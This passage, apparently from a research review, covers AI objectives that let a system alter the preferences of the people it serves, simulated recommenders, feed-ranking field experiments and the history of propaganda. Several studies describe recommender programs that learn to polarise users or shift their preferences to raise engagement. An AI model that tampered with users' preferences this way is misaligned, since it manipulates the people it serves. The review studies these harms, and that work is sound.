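| Final reward | The person as they end up | Yes | Yes | Ignores what earlier versions of the person wanted |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | No | Yes | Locks in early preferences, even if the person later regrets them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone |
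| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | No | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, counting one step only | No | Yes | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
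| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | No | No | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, although it sounds sensible because people often judge things better in hindsight. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 points because the converted Bob does the scoring, while leaving him alone earns only 10. The usual way of training language models on human approval comes closest to this objective, since people score a reply after reading it.

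A system using initial reward scores everything by a person's original preferences, but it can still have reason to change that person a great deal. It has no reason to change the original Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he happens to recover. It fails differently with Derek, whose original self wants him to be a poet. The system makes him one and keeps encouraging him, even though the new Derek scores every step of that life at −10.

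Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This works in the paper's example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either career.

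Few real choices are this easy. Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the system can only leave him alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that avoiding harm to any possible self isn't enough without a way to evaluate changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues largely agree with the first point. They suggest that if a system has no action that all versions of its user would accept, its designers should ask whether to build it.

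They also argue that no formula of this kind can work in every case. In an appendix example with the same numbers as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. Diana scores the nudge at −100 when she is tired and +100 when she is energetic. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. Any objective that depends only on the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong.

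A designer could account for what makes the cases different in a single example, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, holidays and politics all at once, and nobody can list in advance what matters in each case. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies moral preferences that shift over time, similarly argues that designers have to know why a preference changed before they can decide whether to follow it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the problem for whole populations whose norms drift.

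### Simulated recommenders

The DR-MDP came after several years of experiments with simulated users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning program starts to act on an incentive that its designers thought they had hidden from it. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point at the current step and raised it by a full point at the next. Since the designers rewarded the program only for the current step, it should never have cooperated, and ordinary learning programs almost never did.

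The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, running many programs side by side and regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its current reward, but those that had happened to cooperate on the previous step scored better at selection, so they were copied more often.

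Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and where users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Adding the outer loop made the program's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift earlier and further. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user. The researchers tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, which had worked in the simpler tests but didn't work well here. The experiment shows that a change in training methods can increase the drift even when the stated goal stays the same. It can't show that real readers would drift, because the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation.

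Kasirzadeh and Evans had a program make 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Following some field research on polarisation, the researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make partisan users more partisan.

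The program learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. For the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, whom it could not polarise, but it did use it on partisan users who were not in its training.

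This is the clearest demonstration of Russell's argument, because the program gave up clicks to change people and then gained from the change. But the gains were small. A crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then kept recommending the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that banned tampering strategies might lose little money.

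*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a way to keep recommenders from changing users' preferences. The researchers simulated users and represented their preferences as directions on a circle. Users who preferred certain directions made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those directions. The researchers compared a recommender that looked one step ahead, one with a long horizon, and one with a long horizon and a penalty for changing users. They scored the items users chose against the users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if a feed had shown them items at random.

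| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by herding users into one region of the circle, where they chose items that would not have interested them originally. The one-step recommender moved users in the same way but less far. The penalty prevented most of this movement. The penalised recommender's high scores in the last two columns aren't surprising, because its training rewarded all three scores equally. Its loss of engagement matters more. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily, though only about 8% less than the one-step recommender.

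The penalty needs an estimate of how people would respond to a feed that doesn't exist yet. The researchers trained a model on past choices to make this estimate, and it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. The random feed is more doubtful. It is meant to show how people would change if no recommender were steering them, but its odd mixture of content influences them too. A penalty based on it also discourages improvements that a user might welcome.

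In later models, users can resist being changed. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users notice their opinions moving and click less, which limits how far a platform can shift them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that such users can prevent long-run drift, but under the strategy it studies, they eventually stop clicking altogether. This still leaves them better off if they care enough about keeping their opinions. The defence only works for people who notice the drift and object to it, and slow changes are hard to notice.

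Some researchers now use language models to simulate users, which may produce more lifelike behaviour than a few probabilities can. But in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user kept browsing also affected what that user liked. If simulated users change in ways their designers didn't intend, a researcher could easily blame the recommender.

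### Whether real recommenders plan and predict well enough

The simulations all use small worlds that their designers built to make influence possible. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Real recommenders might not plan far enough ahead for this to matter. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a short horizon should in theory keep a program from learning to influence people, because their opinions change too slowly for the effect to show up within that horizon.

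The objection was stronger when platforms counted single clicks. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that YouTube switched from click rates to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012, and that other platforms also came to rely on signals such as viewing time, completion and shares. A session is still far shorter than the months it might take to change someone's values. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning, whose main attraction is that it can take later rewards into account.

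A system designed to look only one step ahead can still optimise over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a recommender that predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible video, then picks the video with the highest prediction. YouTube chose videos in roughly this way in 2016. The length of a session also depends on what the system shows later, so each time engineers retrain it on new records, its predictions reflect its latest behaviour and its choices improve again. Under ideal conditions, this cycle ends in the same policy as full long-term planning. The proof assumes accurate predictions and users who respond in a stable way, and real platforms also filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy.

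Companies may also lengthen the system's time horizon themselves. If engineers test several versions of a feed for three months and keep the one that retains the most users, their selection works much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. The company can end up with the version that changes people most profitably even if no version plans beyond the next click.

The other half of the objection is that recommenders predict people too poorly to steer them. The news simulation by Krueger and colleagues gives this some support. The outer loop increased the drift in users' interests only among programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and it reduced the drift among weaker programs. The 60% threshold applies only to that simulation, but the result suggests that the danger grows as prediction improves.

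Prediction is improving, at least on research datasets. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that divides a user's long history at the points where their preferences seem to have shifted. Adding it to three existing recommenders made each more accurate. But a program that can follow changes in Ana's interests can't necessarily cause them. To steer her towards barbecue, it would have to learn how her interests respond to particular videos, and her history mixes those responses with the effects of everything else that happened to her.

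But a program, like the advertiser with two posters, can profit from an effect without understanding it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and their engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. This shows that a real recommender can make a short-lived change in behaviour last, although the experiment measured engagement and so doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

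Even the platforms have difficulty measuring whether this happens to people's preferences. If a recommender predicts its users better after many rounds of retraining, it may have learned more about them, they may have changed for unrelated reasons, or its recommendations may have made them easier to predict. The platform's records can look the same in each case. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Measuring it requires experiments that change what some real users see and then survey them instead of relying on their clicks.

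## Attention platforms

Researchers have run several experiments of this kind on X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Bluesky, lasting from ten days to six months. Nearly all the survey questions were about politics, so the experiments measured attitudes and opinions more than values.

### How a feed gets its order

When Ana opens a social media app, a program gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from elsewhere. It predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest scores go to the top:

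score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + ...

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of user response to a post, including sharing it, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) adds that TikTok reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

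Engineers choose how much weight each predicted action gets, and these weights can affect the ranking more than the predictions do. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. Ana has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.34. She has a 2% chance of liking a post that calls vegetarians hypocrites and a 3% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83. The post about vegetarians ranks first, although Ana is ten times as likely to like the photo.

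### What people respond to and what they say they want

A platform can easily record that Ana replied to the post about hypocrites, but not whether she was glad to have seen it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users with inconsistent preferences, who act on impulse and would choose differently on reflection. In its model, even a platform that wants to make its users happy can fail if it judges their happiness by their behaviour. How badly it fails depends on the content. If the posts that hold people longest are also the ones they value, maximising engagement does little harm.

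Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with its chronological feed in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), was more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). It also left users feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (0.18 SD).

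When the researchers reordered the tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility considerably without making the feed more one-sided.

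*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a controlled experiment in which about 1,500 participants used a miniature platform. Participants often found high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but those posts tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the effects varied a lot by topic and that the feeds were only three posts long.

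Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about the 19 values in an updated version of Schwartz's scheme, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values tended to match those in posts from the accounts they followed (an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). But they had a slight negative correlation with the values in the posts that X's program promoted from those accounts (−0.15). The program tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring for others. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

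The researchers think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but some of their replies argued with posts that didn't. A program that treats an angry reply as strong interest will show the user more posts that make them angry. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it with an experiment, and the records of individual responses came from only 149 people. The researchers also measured users' values just once, so the mismatch they found between those values and users' feeds doesn't show that the feeds had changed anyone's values.

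### Selection, social reward and habit

A platform can affect people by selecting what they see, by rewarding what they post and by making them come back more often.

Ranking can affect which posts people choose without their noticing. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of popular Reddit posts, varying the order of the posts. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, though people rarely mentioned position as a reason. Position did not change how trustworthy or well made they thought the post was. Ranking therefore seems to direct attention, while any change of opinion comes from what people then read. People also choose much of what they see themselves. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions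 and links from other sites, although many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

In 2021, the psychologist William Brady and three colleagues found that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Chan and colleagues cite similar research in which people who suddenly became popular posted more often and imitated whatever had made them popular. Some people may express more outrage than they feel because they have an audience, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification. But other users who see their posts may take them as evidence of what everyone thinks.

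Notifications, autoplaying videos and endless feeds can turn checking an app into a habit. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) paid smartphone users to cut down on social media for three weeks. People continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habitual. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A habit of checking an app gives selection and social reward more time to change people's values, even if the habit itself doesn't change them.

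Most of the large experiments have changed only selection, which outside researchers can alter more easily than likes or notifications.

### The experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's cooperation. X's default feed is ranked and includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Its chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed 4,965 of them.

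Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In each case, they compared people who switched with similar people who did not.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
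| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

No figure in the last column differs reliably from zero. An effect of 0.12 SD moves the average person to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

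Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. After the switch, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

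Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow the accounts it promoted, and the chronological feed will keep delivering their posts. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. The people who switched it off did not noticeably change whom they followed. However, the researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing different groups, not by switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

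The main result also depends on a fairly small part of the sample, the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed (626 in one group and 580 in the other). The findings about whom they followed come from only 556 of them. For the combined measure of attitudes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could easily be much smaller or larger than the estimated 0.12 SD.

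These people had also chosen an unusual setting. They were slightly older and more educated than the other participants, and more of them used X for news. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but people who like to control their own feeds may differ in unmeasured ways. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

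An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) argued that the shift might be a by-product of the competition for attention. On this view, X's algorithm promoted political posts that got strong reactions, and in that country and year those posts happened to be more conservative. The same kind of algorithm might push people in another direction elsewhere.

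### Experiments on other feeds

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found that changing people's feeds had almost no effect on their political attitudes. The economist Cunningham (2023) reviewed three of their experiments. One put posts in chronological order, one removed posts that other users had reshared, and one reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. After about six weeks, none had changed affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other) by as much as 0.03 standard deviations (SD). Removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD, but the researchers found no significant change in opinions on issues.

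Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tried a more targeted change. They suspected that a feed polarises people only if it shows them polarising material. During the 2024 election campaign, they used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that 1,256 people took part. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had changed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that people became colder towards the other party when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer.

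*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking programs on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension during the six months around the 2024 election. One program promoted compassionate and reasoned posts, and another did the same while also demoting insults and outrage. A third added reliable news, a fourth promoted political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth showed people posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

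Together, the five programs reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. This included a 1.5-degree reduction in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, about as much as the gap normally grows in two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. Only adding news (0.044 SD) and combining promotion with demotion (0.042 SD) had statistically significant effects individually, but the differences between programs were too small to show which worked best.

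The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Although they felt less hostile, they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD).

Brady and colleagues built whole feeds on Bluesky and assigned 2,000 users to one of three for eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Users of the engagement feed came to believe that people in their network were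 more hostile to the other party, but did not noticeably change what they posted, liked or shared.

They also became worse at judging what other people thought of toxic posts, although the published accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that they underestimated other people's tolerance of such posts, and Brady suggests this was because they had seen many people object to them. The Northwestern account quotes Brady describing the opposite error.

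A summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports no detectable change in how extreme people's opinions on issues were. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement, so the people who reward outrage may be a small minority.

The feed that limited extreme users contained less outrage than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed Bluesky more with it after the election. Its low toxicity is unsurprising because it also demoted posts that were likely to be toxic. People didn't seem to miss those posts, which is the more useful result.

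### How all these results can be true

The experiments differ in what they did to people's feeds and what they measured afterwards.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Attitudes that moved | Attitudes that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, switched on | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Policy priorities, opinions on current news | Partisanship, affective polarisation |
| X, switched off | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected | All of those above |
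| Meta | Chronological order, no reshares or fewer like-minded sources | About 6 weeks before the survey | None detected | Affective polarisation, opinions on issues |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 10 days | Affective polarisation | |
| Stray and colleagues | Five kinds of constructive content | 6 months | Affective polarisation, trust in other people | Support for political violence, empathy |
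| Bluesky | Engagement ranking or limits on extreme users | 8 weeks | Beliefs about other people's hostility | Extremity of opinions on issues |

Meta's researchers took people off a ranked feed they were used to, and Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X. Neither team found that this had any political effect. Only the X experiment also gave the ranked feed to people who had not been using it, and their opinions changed.

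Ranking also affected political content differently on Facebook and X. Munger, a political scientist, points out that Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content than its chronological feed, and much less content from untrustworthy sources. Switching to the chronological feed therefore gave Facebook users more politics, whereas on X it gave them less. Facebook was also changing its program at the time. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* describes temporary emergency measures that reduced misinformation after the election, which make it harder to tell how the program normally behaves.

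The results from Meta and from Stray and colleagues are also compatible, although people often describe the first as "no effect" and the second as a success. Meta's experiments had a margin of error of about 0.03 SD on affective polarisation, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 SD, the size that Stray and colleagues found.

Leaving a platform is a bigger change than reordering its posts. When researchers paid people to stop using Facebook for a month in 2018, an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. But Cunningham found that the index depended heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who leave Facebook see less of the news their friends share. People's warmth towards the parties did not detectably change.

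### Societies, adolescents, years and values

In all these experiments, both groups live in the same society. If engagement ranking leads politicians and journalists to be angrier, both groups will hear them, and comparing the groups will miss the effect. The same is true if Ana's feed changes how she talks to her colleagues. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted their programs, partly because creators would adapt and partly because the browser extension couldn't change the feeds on people's phones.

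Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments could measure. If those experiments missed an effect of 0.03 SD, the total might be as large as 0.6 SD, just over half of the 1.1 SD rise in affective polarisation in the United States over 40 years. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of that rise. American polarisation was rising for about 20 years before social media existed, it rose fastest among groups that used the internet least, and other countries with social media have not seen a consistent increase.

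Adolescents are largely missing from this evidence. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and the studies by Milli et al. and Stray et al. included only adults. Someone who has voted in eight elections may be harder to influence than a 14-year-old who is still forming political views, but these experiments can't show whether that is true. None of them lasted longer than six months. Effects could fade as people get used to a feed, or grow as they follow more accounts that the feed has promoted.

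None of the researchers measured people's basic values before and after changing their feeds. The policy priorities in the X experiment come closest, because they concern what people think matters. But someone who ranks immigration higher than before may have the same values and just have seen more posts about it. Warmth towards a party is an attitude to a group, and a view of how hostile other people are is a belief rather than a value. Partisanship, which is usually more stable than any of these, did not change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest in University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, but these identities might also never have shifted.

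### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

If engagement is a poor guide to people's values, a platform could ask them about their values instead. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this with Schwartz's 19 values. A language model reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the system ranks posts by the total:

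score = sum over all 19 values of (user's weight × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose Ana gives caring a weight of 1, preserving nature 0.5, power −1 and everything else 0. A post about an animal sanctuary that scores 5 for caring and 4 for nature gets 5 + 2 = 7 points, and a video of a barbecue champion humiliating a rival, which scores 4 for power, gets −4, regardless of how many replies either receives.

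On a six-point scale, the language model's scores differed from the mean of several human ratings by about one point on average. Individual human raters did slightly worse. A one-point error is fairly large, but people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

In the first test, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then reordered posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's most important values, and showed the result beside X's usual ranking without saying which was which. People identified the feed ranked by the value in 76% of trials, against 50% expected from guessing. They always recognised feeds ranked by the preservation of nature, but did no better than chance on avoiding upsetting others, perhaps because that value is hard to see in a post.

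In the second test, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. They found it harder to recognise their feeds as they adjusted more values at once, but this effect levelled off. Their settings often matched their personal values, and the resulting feeds had almost no resemblance to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06 between the two rankings.

These tests show that people can tell the feeds apart, but not that the feeds are good for them. The researchers could reorder only posts that X's program had already selected, and people looked at the results for minutes rather than months. People may also want to see things that don't match their values, such as news about a politician they despise. If Ana never returns to the sliders, her feed will keep following the values she had on the day she set them. This resembles the initial-reward objective, which can lock in a person's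 early preferences.

Bluesky already lets people choose between different feeds. Some members of the team behind the five-program experiment are now building free ranking software for it, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a company or a government could use the method behind the sliders to impose its own values on users.

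## Propaganda and indoctrination

Governments tried to change what people value long before social media platforms ranked feeds. Propaganda is organised mass communication meant to move an audience toward its sponsor's ends. The sponsor is often a state, but it can also be a party, a church or a company. Propaganda doesn't have to be false, so a health ministry's nationwide campaign of accurate posters about bowel cancer also counts. Indoctrination is a narrower term for teaching people a doctrine over a long period, usually while they are young, in a way that discourages them from questioning it.

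People have disagreed about how well propaganda works for at least a century. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) recounts that the American journalist Walter Lippmann thought in 1922 that citizens were largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, argued in 1928 that even distorted messages often contain useful information.

### Four ways propaganda can work

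Suppose the government of Ana's country wants everyone to eat more beef. It could go about this in several ways.

Propaganda could make claims, for example that beef prevents anaemia. If Ana believes this, she may eat beef for her health, which she already cared about. Claims mostly change beliefs and the attitudes that depend on them. They can also affect values through the moral piggybacking that Feinberg and colleagues described, as when a broadcaster tells people who care about their country that vegetarians are ruining its farmers.

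Propaganda could signal what other people accept. If television shows a crowded beef festival every weekend, Ana may conclude that her neighbours love beef and keep her objections to herself, even if the broadcasts don't convince her. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, suggest that propaganda can control dissent better by shaping what people think of others than by targeting their own views directly. Someone who thinks the neighbours believe the broadcasts won't expect them to join a protest. At first this changes only conduct, and much of the result is preference falsification. Later it can change values among children who never hear an objection.

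Propaganda could work by displaying the government's power. Portraits of a prize bull on every lamp-post may convince nobody that bulls are admirable, but everyone can see that the government put them up and that no one dares to take them down. This changes what people do without changing their values, or even turns their values against the government.

It could also use the schools. Children who read for ten years that beef made the nation strong have few settled views that compete with the lesson, and the teachers who give it also mark their exams. Of the four methods, schooling is the most likely to change what people value for its own sake.

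A single broadcast can persuade people, make them fear its sponsor and lead them to think everyone else agrees. A researcher who observes only that people acted differently after hearing it often can't tell which of these effects changed their behavior.

### The persuasion rate

Suppose a campaign increases turnout at an election by one percentage point. This sounds feeble, but it might not be if few people received the message or if nearly everyone was going to vote anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare studies by their persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change what they do, out of those who received the message and weren't already going to do what it asked:

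persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) ÷ [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y₀)]

- y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks.
- e_T and e_C are the shares of each group who receive the message.
- y₀ is the share who would have done it without any message. Researchers who can't observe this use y_C instead.

In their example, a get-out-the-vote letter reaches 10% of the treatment group and nobody in the control group. 80% of people would vote without the letter, and it raises turnout by one percentage point. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = 50%. In a treatment group of 1,000 people, 100 get the letter, 80 of them would have voted anyway, and 10 of the other 20 vote because of it.

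| Message | Change in the whole group | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Card reminding people to register to vote, 1920s | 33% to 42% registered | 13.4% |
| Door-to-door canvassing to raise turnout, New Haven, 1998 | 44.8% to 47.2% voted | 15.6% |
| Arrival of Fox News on local cable, 2000 | +0.4 points for Republicans | 11.6% |
| Access to Russia's one independent national TV network, 1999 | +2.2 points for the anti-government party | 10.2% |
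| Free subscription to the *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | +11.2 points for Democrats | 20.0% |

The last three changes in vote share differ widely, but the persuasion rates are fairly close because the three outlets reached very different shares of voters. (For vote shares, the formula needs a small adjustment because a message can affect both whether people vote and whom they vote for.) The newspaper result calls for some caution because the experiment found no significant effects on most of its measures, and people who received a right-wing paper also seemed to vote Democratic slightly more often.

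Persuasion rates can mislead in other ways. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people who acted because of a message. The rate also measures only behaviour, so a man who votes for a party because its broadcasts frightened him counts as persuaded just as much as a neighbour who has come to share its ideals.

### Radio in Germany

German radio in the early 1930s comes close to a natural experiment, because its political content reversed within a few years. Stations carried almost no politics until 1929. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then introduced pro-government political news and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

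Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, which they calculated from the position and power of the transmitters. While radio favoured the Weimar government, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive it. They estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The effect reversed after the Nazis took power, and they estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. That difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

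Assuming four voters listened to each registered radio, the persuasion rates were 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The gap doesn't show that the democratic government's propaganda was better, because the Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of supporting a party than into it, since they can stay at home on election day.

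Transmitters were not placed at random, and signal strength was related to some features of a district, such as its share of white-collar workers. The researchers adjusted for these features and for earlier votes, and found that radio had no effect on the 1928 election, before it carried politics. This makes it less likely that a hidden difference between districts explains the results. But votes don't measure what people valued. Some may have switched because the chancellor on the radio looked like the winner, in a month when his government was arresting Communist leaders.

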